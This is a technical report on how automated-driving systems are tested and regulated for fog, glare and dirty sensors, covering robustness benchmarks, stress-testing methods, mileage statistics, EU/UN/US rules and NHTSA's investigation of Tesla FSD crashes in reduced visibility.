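Models A and B both have a corruption error of 48/100, or 48 per cent, although A misses nearly twice as many pedestrians as B in dense fog and far fewer in light fog. A relative version of the measure subtracts each system's clear-air error from every term. Model A scores (48 − 6)/(100 − 45), or 76 per cent, and B scores (48 − 42)/(100 − 45), or 11 per cent. B therefore looks far more robust, even though it misses seven times as many pedestrians as A in clear air.

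The same thing happens with real models. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) applies corruption-error ratios to planning errors and collisions, and one model scored well on collisions because its collision rate was already high with undamaged images. A corruption error is therefore hard to interpret without the clean result. Neither version measures whether the system detected the fog. If A reliably detects dense fog and stops the car in time, its 30 per cent is much less of a problem.

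### How recent driving models perform

The largest recent comparison covers vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text directly into a planned path. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests several of them under the same disturbances on 12,146 recorded scenes. Each model planned four seconds of driving, and a simple simulation scored the plan from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort and distance from danger. A collision or leaving the road could reduce the score to zero. The other traffic did not react to the plan, so the test is closer to replay than to a closed-loop test.

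| Model | Clean | Blur | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveBase+ | 91.3 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 86.0 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.9 | 89.2 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.5 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.4 | 88.2 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 84.2 | 59.2 | 56.9 |

On clean images, less than two points separate these models. In synthetic snow the gap is 32 points, and the order changes. Across the wider comparison, snow reversed the order of 17 out of 55 pairs of models. (DriveBase+ is the team's own model, which they designed after studying the weaknesses of the others.)

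Even the small losses may matter. ReCogDrive-8B loses 2.2 points in fog. If the whole loss came from scenes whose score fell from 91 to zero, the model would newly fail in about one scene in 41.

Fu and colleagues also tested a common remedy, training on damaged images. Training on blurred and darkened images reduced the average number of points a model lost under those two disturbances from 2.2 to 0.4. It also helped with motion blur, but hardly at all with noise or image compression. A developer who tests with the same disturbances used in training will therefore overestimate how robust the car is. Further training by trial and error, which rewarded good driving on clean images, partly undid the benefit. Afterwards, the model made more progress along the road on blurred images but kept less distance from danger.

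A small drop in score can also mean that a model makes little use of its camera. An early version of one model, NoRD, scored 76.6 on clean images and 76.8 in synthetic rain. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models for this problem in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, using questions about road scenes under 15 kinds of image damage. Most models' scores barely changed, but people's scores on questions about what the car itself was doing fell from 69.5 to 54.1, so the damage did remove useful information.

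The team then gave the models completely black images. GPT-4o answered 59.5 per cent of multiple-choice questions about surrounding objects correctly, against 59.0 per cent with the pictures. Its answers were evidently guesses based on the wording of the questions and on what usually happens on roads. Other models did much worse without images, including one that fell from 60 to 23.5 per cent. These models are now old, but the black-image test is still an easy way to check any claim of robustness. Xie and colleagues also found that the models' answers tended to mention the damage only when a question drew attention to it, which makes them a poor basis for detecting degradation.

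Most benchmarks damage the whole image evenly, but a patch of mud or glare may cover just the object the car most needs to detect. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) compares damage placed over a road user in the car's path with equally severe damage elsewhere in the same rows of the image. When the road user was hidden, two of three vision-language-action planners treated the covered area as open road and kept their speed or increased it. Only Qwen-Drive slowed down.

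Estimating the severity of image damage is also difficult. *DRIVE-C* (2026) provides images with 12 kinds of damage at graded severities, and a baseline model meant to give lower health scores to more heavily damaged images. The scores tracked darkness well (a correlation of 0.77 with the true severity) but failed on poor focus (0.12) and snow (0.29). A car that used such a score to set its speed would slow down at dusk but might not slow down in a snowstorm.

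### Fog chambers, tracks and dirty lenses

A weather chamber is a long hall where nozzles produce fog or rain while instruments measure the visibility. Testers can record the same scene in clear air and in fog, which is rarely possible on the open road. A car at 100 km/h would cross the 200-metre chamber that Walz and colleagues used in seven seconds and need nearly half its length to brake, so chambers are better for testing sensors than for testing the whole response from detection to a safe stop. Testers also have to measure the weather they produce, because it can be much less intense than the nominal setting.

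To test how a car handles a dirty sensor, a tester can spread dust, mud or water on the sensor's cover, measure how much of the signal still gets through, and then check whether the car detects the problem, washes the sensor and slows down. The tester also needs to control the timing, because mud that has dried on a radar before the test causes a much milder failure.

Test tracks have room for full-speed braking, but their operators can't control when fog forms, which limits what consumer ratings can cover. Euro NCAP's 2026 ratings, which assess driver assistance and emergency braking in ordinary cars, include poor visibility for the first time among their "robustness layers", or variations on the standard tests. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that the layers carry about 10 per cent of the score for frontal and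 lane-departure collisions. One of the 13 layers covers rain, fog, dirt, ice and moisture together. If all 13 counted equally, it would be worth less than 1 per cent of that score.

For that layer, Euro NCAP relies on manufacturers' own road data, rather than its own tests, to show that the function stays available in bad weather. Palao and colleagues say that some loss of performance is acceptable. Euro NCAP treats low sun the same way. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets out track tests with roadside clutter, hidden pedestrians and oncoming headlights at night, but none with rain or fog.

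This is understandable, because a rating has to be repeatable and two laboratories can't produce the same fog bank. But independent tests are valuable. In the programme's own research, some cars that did well in the standard tests braked far less effectively when testers added traffic cones or a parked car to the scene. Those failures occurred in good visibility, and a buyer has only the manufacturer's evidence that fog wouldn't cause worse ones. Perez and colleagues, who ran the track tests of a camera and a radar in darkness, expect from earlier research that the untested weather layers will significantly affect perception.

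### How close synthetic weather comes to the real thing

Direct comparisons are scarce because, as *FogDrive* points out, lighting and traffic differ in real fog, and there is seldom a matching clear recording of the same scene. There is also no agreed measure of realism, so *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) used two tests. It asked people to compare pairs of foggy images made from the same clear photograph by different methods, and separately measured how well software detected objects. The results can differ because a person judges the overall look of a scene, while a detector may depend on a few faint edges.

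There is fairly good evidence that synthetic weather helps in training. In 2018, Christos Sakaridis and colleagues found that software trained on synthetic fog was better at labelling real foggy streets. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that training their steering network on artificial disturbances made it more robust to rain and glare without harming its normal driving.

Synthetic images, however, must be more accurate for testing than for training. Training can help if the images are difficult in roughly the right way, but a test of whether a car is safe in 50-metre fog must be as difficult as the real fog. In Ritter's track test, for example, headlight glare in the fog probably helped to hide the pedestrians. Synthetic images made with only the usual fog formula would leave out that glare and make the scene easier for the software.

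Testers could measure such errors in a fog chamber. They would record a scene in clear air and in real fog, add synthetic fog of the same density to the clear recording, and compare the distances at which the software detects a pedestrian. If it detects the pedestrian at 30 metres in the synthetic fog but at 20 in the real fog, the car at 50 km/h in the first table would stop with 4 metres to spare in simulation but hit the pedestrian at 28 km/h in reality.

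## Searching for rare failures and deciding how much testing is enough

A tester who picks sequences of disturbances by hand can try only a tiny fraction of them. If a simulator can apply any of ten levels of disturbance at each of 20 moments in an approach to a junction, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and only a few may end in a crash. Search algorithms can find some of these crashes, and statistical methods can estimate how often they would occur on the road. How much testing is enough depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what regulators accept.

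### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated it on a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions between aircraft. The method treats the system under test as a sealed box and repeats the same steps many times:

1. The simulator starts a scenario, such as a car cutting in ahead of a truck.
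2. At each moment *t*, the search algorithm chooses a disturbance *a*ₜ, such as a 2-metre error in the truck's estimate of the car's position.
3. The driving software reacts to the false position, and the simulator moves both vehicles forward.
4. The run ends with a collision or when time runs out, and the algorithm receives its score.
5. The algorithm adjusts its choices to score better on the next run.

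This is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and reported that a neural network trained this way searched more efficiently than an older technique and found failures that were more likely to occur.

The scoring rule, called the reward, makes the algorithm prefer probable failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used this version:

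| Moment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step during the run | log *p*(*a*ₜ) |
| The run ends in a collision | 0 |
| The run ends without one | −*α* − *c*·*d*ₘᵢₙ |

Here *p*(*a*ₜ) is the assumed probability of the disturbance, *d*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest distance between the two vehicles, and *α* and *c* are constants. Without the final penalty, the algorithm would score best by barely disturbing the truck. With *α* at 5,000 and *c* at 1,000, the penalty is 7,000 points if the vehicles miss by 2 metres and 5,500 if they miss by half a metre, so the algorithm learns to bring them closer together.

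Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a single one-in-a-million disturbance would cause a crash, and so would three milder ones in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 50, or 1 in 125,000 for all three. The rewards are −13.8 for the single disturbance and −11.7 for the three, so the algorithm favors the milder sequence.

Warner and colleagues, from Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics, applied adaptive stress testing (AST) to a commercial planner for automated trucks. They distorted the truck's estimate of the position of a car cutting in. A simple textbook model of a driver crashed in 40.1 per cent of runs with random distortions, but the commercial planner was much harder to make crash.

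| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The 94.6 per cent shows that the planner has a weakness that 26 hours of random simulation did not reveal. The figure is not a crash rate, because the algorithm had spent 1,000 earlier runs learning how to cause crashes. The trained algorithm also caused a crash in every run with the cut-in moved 5 metres closer or further away, so the weakness was not specific to one exact layout.

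AST tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, and also found that many of the crashes were unavoidable. They added knowledge about driving to the reward, which produced a wider range of failures. Warner and colleagues saw the repetition too. Their diffusion-based method repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30 per cent of its disturbances. It found fewer crashes, but they were more varied and more probable. Avoiding four of its nine collisions would have required harder braking than the truck could manage. The other five were planner failures, which an engineer can fix.

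The size of the penalty, *α*, also affects which crashes AST finds. In a preliminary comparison, reducing *α* from 10,000 to 1,000 lowered AST's collision rate from 96 to 72 per cent, but the crashes it found were much more probable. A developer who reports only the number of failures found has an incentive to choose the larger penalty, even if the crashes it finds would hardly ever happen.

For degraded sensing, the main limitation of the truck experiment is that the simulated errors shifted the other car's measured position but never hid the car. Their typical size along the road was 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance, or 2 metres for a car 50 metres away. Warner and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, arguing that any sensor that meets it should be at least as safe as the simulated one. In fog, however, the truck may not detect the car at all, and the simulated errors don't cover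 that case. AST could also search over missed detections, but someone would first have to specify how probable each one is.

### Importance sampling

A collection of crashes doesn't show how often crashes will happen. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for individual failures usually cover only some of the conditions that cause them. Estimating the failure rate by plain random sampling is slow because a failure with probability *p* takes about 1/*p* runs to appear once, as *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) explains.

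Importance sampling tests hard cases more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of conditions *x* on the road and *q*(*x*) their probability in the test, the estimated failure rate over *N* runs is

*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ 1[failure]·*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where 1[failure] is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one drive in 10,000 meets a pedestrian in dense fog, and the car hits the pedestrian in a tenth of those cases. The true failure rate is then 1 in 100,000 drives. A tester who puts dense fog and a pedestrian in half of 1,000 simulated drives would expect about 50 collisions. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again 1 in 100,000. The typical error of that estimate is about 14 per cent. Plain random sampling would need more than five million runs to do as well.

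Shuo Feng and colleagues published the best-known demonstration for automated driving in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated drivers, using only safety-critical moments, to make occasional dangerous manoeuvres around an automated car. They then reweighted the results to correct for how often those manoeuvres occur in normal traffic. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The team also used it on test tracks, where a real car reacted to simulated traffic. The search varied the actions of other drivers but not the weather.

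Importance sampling is now common in simulation-based testing of automated driving, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce test effort. The review stresses that results from a deliberately skewed test must be corrected for that skew before they represent real driving. Warner and colleagues' truck study used methods from the same family to find and classify failures, not to estimate a failure rate.

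### When the assumed probabilities are wrong

The correction relies on *p*(*x*), which for bad weather and dirty sensors is often a guess. If the encounter in the fog example actually happens in one drive in 1,000, the real failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times the estimate. Running a million more simulations would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

Wrong assumptions about how conditions combine can cause larger errors. If the tester assumes that camera and lidar failures are independent when 5 per cent of them share a cause such as spray, the estimated risk from losing both can be 50 times too low, as in the earlier example of two redundant channels.

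A poor choice of *q*(*x*) can make a test miss a hazard altogether. Suppose one real drive in 10,000 passes through thick smoke, in which the car always crashes, but the test includes smoke only once in a million runs. A test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain no smoke, so the estimate will be far too low, and its calculated margin of error will not reflect the error. A common precaution is to draw some of the runs, perhaps a tenth, from *p*(*x*), which caps each run's weight at 10. Even then, smoke would appear only about once in 100,000 runs.

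Weather stations can supply some of the missing frequencies, but an airport station will not record a patch of fog on a nearby bridge, and nobody keeps comparable records of mud on lenses. AST is less sensitive to errors in these frequencies. A wrong *p*(*x*) changes which failure AST ranks as most probable, but an engineer can still replay the failure it finds and repair the software.

### Generating rare weather

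Some developers now simulate rare conditions with world models, neural networks that are trained on recorded drives and generate new sensor data in response to the car's actions. In 2025, the British company Wayve presented GAIA-2, which lets a tester set the weather and time of day for several cameras at once. Waymo followed in February 2026 with a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates matching camera and lidar data, and Waymo's examples included snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a tornado.

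These tools make it much cheaper to repeat a scene in different weather, but fog that looks convincing may have the wrong density. A tester can check this by measuring the contrast of objects at known distances. In fog with 100-metre visibility, a dark object 60 metres away should keep about 10 per cent of its contrast. If it keeps 25 per cent in the generated scene, the visibility there is about 170 metres, and a pass is little evidence that the vehicle can handle the denser fog. The lidar data would need a similar check for false echoes from the fog.

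A world model can also share the weaknesses of the software it tests. If the company has hardly any recordings of smoke, both the world model and the driving software will have learned little about it, and the generated smoke may be unrealistically easy to see through, matching the driving software's own faulty assumptions. The world model also doesn't supply *p*(*x*), so generating a thousand tornadoes doesn't show how often a car will meet one.

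### How many miles would prove it

Testing on real roads doesn't require assumptions about how likely each kind of weather is, because the weather occurs at its true frequency. But fatal crashes are rare, which makes their rate hard to measure. If deaths occur at a rate of *λ* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is exp(−*λn*). This probability falls to 5 per cent when *λn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

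Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this to automated cars in a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so showing that a car is at least as safe takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

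| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human one, after no deaths | 275 million |
| The same, after one death | 435 million |
| Death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion |
| Death rate in fog no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, after no deaths in fog | 27.5 billion |

The last row assumes that fog makes up 1 per cent of driving, so 27.5 billion miles would include 275 million in fog. At Waymo's late-2025 pace of two million miles a week, driving that far would take more than 260 years. A company with 200 million miles would have only 2 million in fog. Even if no one died in those 2 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 150 per 100 million miles, nearly 140 times the human average.

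The comparison sets a somewhat unfair standard for the vehicle, since people also drive worse in fog. If the human death rate in fog were three times the average, the requirement would fall to 9.2 billion miles. That is still too many to drive, and the calculation assumes that the software never changes, although developers update it many times a year. Injuries and minor crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so they yield results sooner and are more useful for observed crash rates. Mileage alone can't provide the proof for fog deaths, though, so developers have to combine it with searches, fault injection and chamber tests.

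The same rule applies to simulations. Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 random simulations without a collision, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3/2,000, or about one in 670 disturbed cut-ins.

### Known and unknown hazards

Developers can organise this evidence using ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on performance insufficiencies, which classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For a known hazardous scenario, such as low sun behind a traffic light, the developer can add a sensor, slow the car or exclude the situation from the operating domain, then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer can't design specific tests for unknown hazardous scenarios, and has to look for them with random searches and long drives, then argue that few remain.

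A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next sensing problem will be of a type never seen before. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of problems recorded. If a fleet has logged 1,000 sensing problems and 40 types have appeared only once, about 4 per cent of new problems will be of a new type. The estimate holds only if future drives resemble past ones, so a fleet that moves from Phoenix to a city with snow has to start counting again.

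The other main voluntary standard is UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. The claim might be that the car avoids pedestrians in fog when visibility is at least 50 metres. The argument would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the car measures its detection distance correctly and that it slows down in time. Chamber tests could support the first and track tests the second. UL 4600 lists many topics to consider, including degraded sensors and weather, but it sets no pass mark or minimum mileage, so two companies could both follow it and accept quite different risks in fog.

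### What European and UN rules require

The most specific binding requirements on weather are in the European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. The vehicle must recognise the conditions that limit its operating domain, including rain, snow, fog and light intensity. It must anticipate leaving that domain and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary. The rules list heavy rain and "low sunlight glaring cameras" among the critical scenarios. The system must still drive safely in these scenarios if they are reasonably foreseeable within its domain.

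However, the manufacturer decides which conditions the vehicle is designed to drive in. It can exclude fog that reduces visibility below a certain distance, and the vehicle then only has to detect that fog and stop safely. The manufacturer also chooses the criteria for acceptable risk, taking account of accident data and how competent, careful people drive. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, so in practice approval has to rest largely on other evidence.

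These rules are in force, but only for small numbers of vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) describes a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. It prepares for lifting the limit first for automated valet parking, where cars drive themselves around a car park at up to 30 km/h. The limit still applies to robotaxis that must handle fog on fast roads.

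The United Nations has produced two wider sets of rules, which its vehicle-regulation forum adopted in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They have different legal effects:

- **UN Regulation 185** is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027.
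- **Global Technical Regulation 26** also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It has no direct force on the road. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating it into national law, but may decline if it gives its reasons.

Both texts depend mainly on the manufacturer's own evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global regulation as requiring a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. It also reports that a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely on these more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft has no single numerical measure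 of performance. Manufacturers cover weather and lighting in their description of the operating domain, so they have to explain how the vehicle handles fog but do not have to pass a standard fog test.

### American plans for competency standards

The United States has no approval step for automated vehicles and, so far, no federal standard for how well they must drive. On 3 September 2026, the Department of Transportation published a national strategy that promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" (US Department of Transportation, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). Fischer (2026) points out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy creates no binding obligations. NHTSA was still preparing an advance notice to seek public comment before proposing any rule.

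The federal rulemaking agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website gave October 2026 as the target for that notice. The agenda's summary describes driving-competency tests that must be "objective, practicable, and repeatable" and would address the areas in which the system drives alone, but it does not mention fog, glare or dirty sensors. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which Fischer expects to cover remote operations, software updates and safety management.

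Repeatability may be the hardest requirement to meet in tests of degraded sensing. NHTSA wants standards that satisfy the "strict objectivity requirements" of American vehicle-safety law, so it faces the same difficulty with fog as Euro NCAP. The agency could instead specify what reaches the sensor, for example by using a film on the lens that blocks half the light, or recorded fog data fed to the software. Such tests would be repeatable but narrow, and a developer could tune a car to pass them. The UN approach can cover any weather, but its quality depends on how critically an authority examines the manufacturer's argument. Using both approaches would work better than using either alone.

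### The hazard nobody imagined

A safety case can cover every hazard on its list thoroughly and still omit the one that causes a crash. For example, it might cover frontal and side collisions in detail but leave out a pedestrian trapped under the car, as happened in the Cruise crash. An assessor who works from the same list is likely to miss the same hazard, and so is a search algorithm that can only vary the disturbances it was given.

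The usual reply is that the developer keeps revising the safety case and the software after approval. It monitors its cars on the road and treats each surprise as evidence against one of the case's assumptions. UL 4600 and the UN rules both require this kind of feedback. The motoring federation FIA takes a similar view of regulation. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the new rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology". The UN group must deliver final drafts of its next amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

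This is a good answer for hazards that are fairly common and easy to notice. A fleet that drives two million miles a week will take about five weeks, on average, to meet a hazard that occurs once in 10 million miles. If the hazard occurs once in 10 million miles *of fog*, and fog makes up 1 per cent of driving, the average wait is nearly ten years. In both cases somebody has to encounter the hazard before the developer can learn from it, and the first encounter may be fatal.

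Monitoring also depends on recognising the event, and Waymo took weeks to identify why its cars were passing school buses. Sensing failures can be even harder to notice. The European rules require a vehicle to record collisions, system failures, emergency operation and minimal risk manoeuvres, but their list of recorded events does not include sensing degraded by weather. A car that fails to detect fog but encounters nobody in it may therefore leave no record of the failure.

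Developers can find some of these cases by reprocessing recorded drives. Once a car has come close to a pedestrian in fog, its software has located the pedestrian and can trace that position back through the earlier frames. If the car first detected the pedestrian at 15 metres but had chosen its speed to suit a detection distance of 30 metres, it made a dangerous error even though nobody was hurt. A regulator that asked developers for these two distances would get evidence about how safely the cars drive in fog long before death statistics could provide any.

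## Crashes in glare, fog and dust with Tesla's driver assistance

Since October 2024, the US regulator NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which a Tesla drove into glare, fog or dust with FSD switched on. FSD is driver assistance, so the driver is the fallback and may be the only protection against a hazard the cameras have missed. The investigation is still open, but the filings describe in unusual detail how a degradation detector performed in real crashes.

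### From four crashes to nine

A 2021 federal order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Four such reports led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. One of the four crashes killed a pedestrian and another involved a reported injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s.

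On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a second and more technical stage. The table compares the first filing with the one that opened this stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Injuries | 1 | 1 |
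| Alleged defect | FSD's engineering controls fail to react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD's degradation detection fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The vehicle figures are estimates of how many Teslas have FSD, not of how many have shown the problem. In addition to the nine, NHTSA is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

The 2026 definition of the defect is narrower than the 2024 one, which covered anything the car might do wrong in fog, such as failing to slow down. Under the new wording, a Tesla could miss a pedestrian in fog without showing the alleged defect, provided it had warned the driver early enough. A Tesla that drove through a dust cloud without recognising it would show the defect even if it hit nothing.

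In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne dust or a light source that stops the system from classifying objects. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. A crash counts if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it began, even if the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment.

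### Warnings that came too late

In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed by March 2026, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, failed to alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers to earlier questions revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA makes this finding only about the additional crashes, though Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* applies it to the crashes in general. The filing does not specify how many additional crashes there were or whether the nine include them.

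We can estimate how early a warning has to come. If a driver needs *t* seconds to take over and then brakes at a steady rate *a*, a car travelling at speed *v* must warn the driver at least

*t* + *v*/(2*a*)

seconds before it would reach a stationary hazard. With the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², a car at 108 km/h has to give 5.7 seconds' warning, when the hazard is still 171 metres away. At 54 km/h, it has to give 4.2 seconds. NHTSA has not published the intervals for the nine crashes, but an alert "immediately before the crash" can hardly have met this standard.

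FSD can give such a warning without detecting the hazard itself. A detector that responds to the fog can alert the driver before any other vehicle is close. Losing track of a vehicle ahead can even help, because a car that disappears from the middle of the lane is a sign of a sensing problem.

The nine crashes are good evidence that the detector can fail in fairly ordinary conditions, but they don't show how often it fails. If it gave an early warning in 99 out of 100 dangerous situations, and drivers always responded to early warnings, every crash would still involve a late or missing alert. A detector that gave an early warning only half the time would produce the same pattern, with 50 times as many crashes. Measuring the detector's reliability requires data from drives that ended safely.

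The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) had already opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports, many of which arrived several months late. The rules at the time mostly required a report within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

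NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints for this investigation. But a driver who received no warning may not have known that the cameras were impaired, and so had no reason to complain about it.

### The removal of radar and the detector that followed

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. At the same time, it developed a degradation detection system and installed it on new and existing cars through a software update. Tesla also switched off the radar in older cars that had it, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. FSD then had to judge the condition of its cameras from their own images, without radar as a check.

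Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the decision. "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," he wrote. Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made the change. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's approach, replies that such radars have been widely available for years.

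The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Bloomberg later reported that the car had been driving towards a low sun on an Arizona interstate. Tesla submitted its crash report on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash, and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. The dates suggest that the crash prompted the update. In the filing that closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA also refers to updates that Tesla made in response to known crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the new detector or which cars had it.

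Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla could run the recorded camera images through the new detector to find out when it would have raised an alarm, but not whether the driver would have reacted, so the update would not necessarily have prevented those crashes. Even if it had prevented all three, six would remain, which suggests that the redesign left much of the problem unsolved.

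During an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had made a breakthrough, called "direct photon counting", that eliminates the degradation glare causes. The term appears to mean that the driving software reads the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture.

Using raw sensor measurements could help in some cases. Suppose a sensor measures brightness on a scale from 0 to 4,095, and the usual processing turns everything above 3,000 white. A van at 3,200 disappears against a sky at 3,600 in the processed picture, but the raw measurements still differ by 400. If the sun pushes both the van and the sky past the pixel's limit, the raw values are identical too. Raw measurements also cannot restore the contrast that fog and dust remove before the light reaches the lens, so even a complete solution to glare would leave a large part of NHTSA's concern unresolved.

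### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, many with several parts. Together they cover most of what an outsider needs to judge a degradation detector. The table shows some of the most important technical requests.

| Information requested | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Size of the training and test datasets, and how many examples show fog, glare or dust | Whether the detector trained on the conditions present in the crashes |
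| Alarm thresholds, with counts of true alarms, false alarms and misses | How Tesla balanced needless warnings against missed degradation |
| Time from an obscured view to its recognition, and from recognition to the alert | Whether a driver has time to respond |
| Maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | What speed is safe in each condition |
| Conditions the system cannot recognise | Where drivers will get no warning at all |
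| Alerts before each crash, and the time from the last one to impact | Whether late warnings are a pattern |
| Monthly mileage with FSD on since July 2024 | How crash numbers relate to use |

The counts of true and false alarms would be misleading without details of the datasets. Only about a third of the alarms from the detector in the earlier example were correct on the road, but 98 per cent would be correct on a test set with equal numbers of degraded and clear images. An alarm half a second before a crash may also count as true, so the counts don't penalise lateness unless Tesla measures it separately.

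In its mileage request, NHTSA asks for miles by driving mode and vehicle model but not by weather or visibility, so it will not be able to calculate a crash rate in fog from these figures alone. The data will also start seven months after the fatal crash.

NHTSA's request for changes that reduced false detections concerns the opposite kind of error. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency, citing a low demonstrated hazard, closed its investigation of those cars on the same day as the letter. If needless braking does little harm, a needless warning should usually do even less, which favors a more sensitive detector. The main counterargument is that drivers learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

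A similar concern might explain Tesla's 2024 decision to switch the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove the chime. Tesla's reasons are not public, and NHTSA has asked for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. A silent yellow message may suit mild degradation, but a driver who is watching the road can easily miss it. If the driver glances at the screen every ten seconds, the message will go unnoticed for five seconds on average, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 150 metres. It is unclear how many of the nine crashes happened after the change.

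NHTSA also wants to know what Tesla understood about its cameras' limits, and when. Tesla submitted the "Radar Saves Us" document during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA has now asked for related messages and test records, the sources of any data, and an explanation of how the document relates to design changes. Electrek infers that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss. That is plausible, but the title would also fit one engineer's proposal or a list of old incidents in which radar helped.

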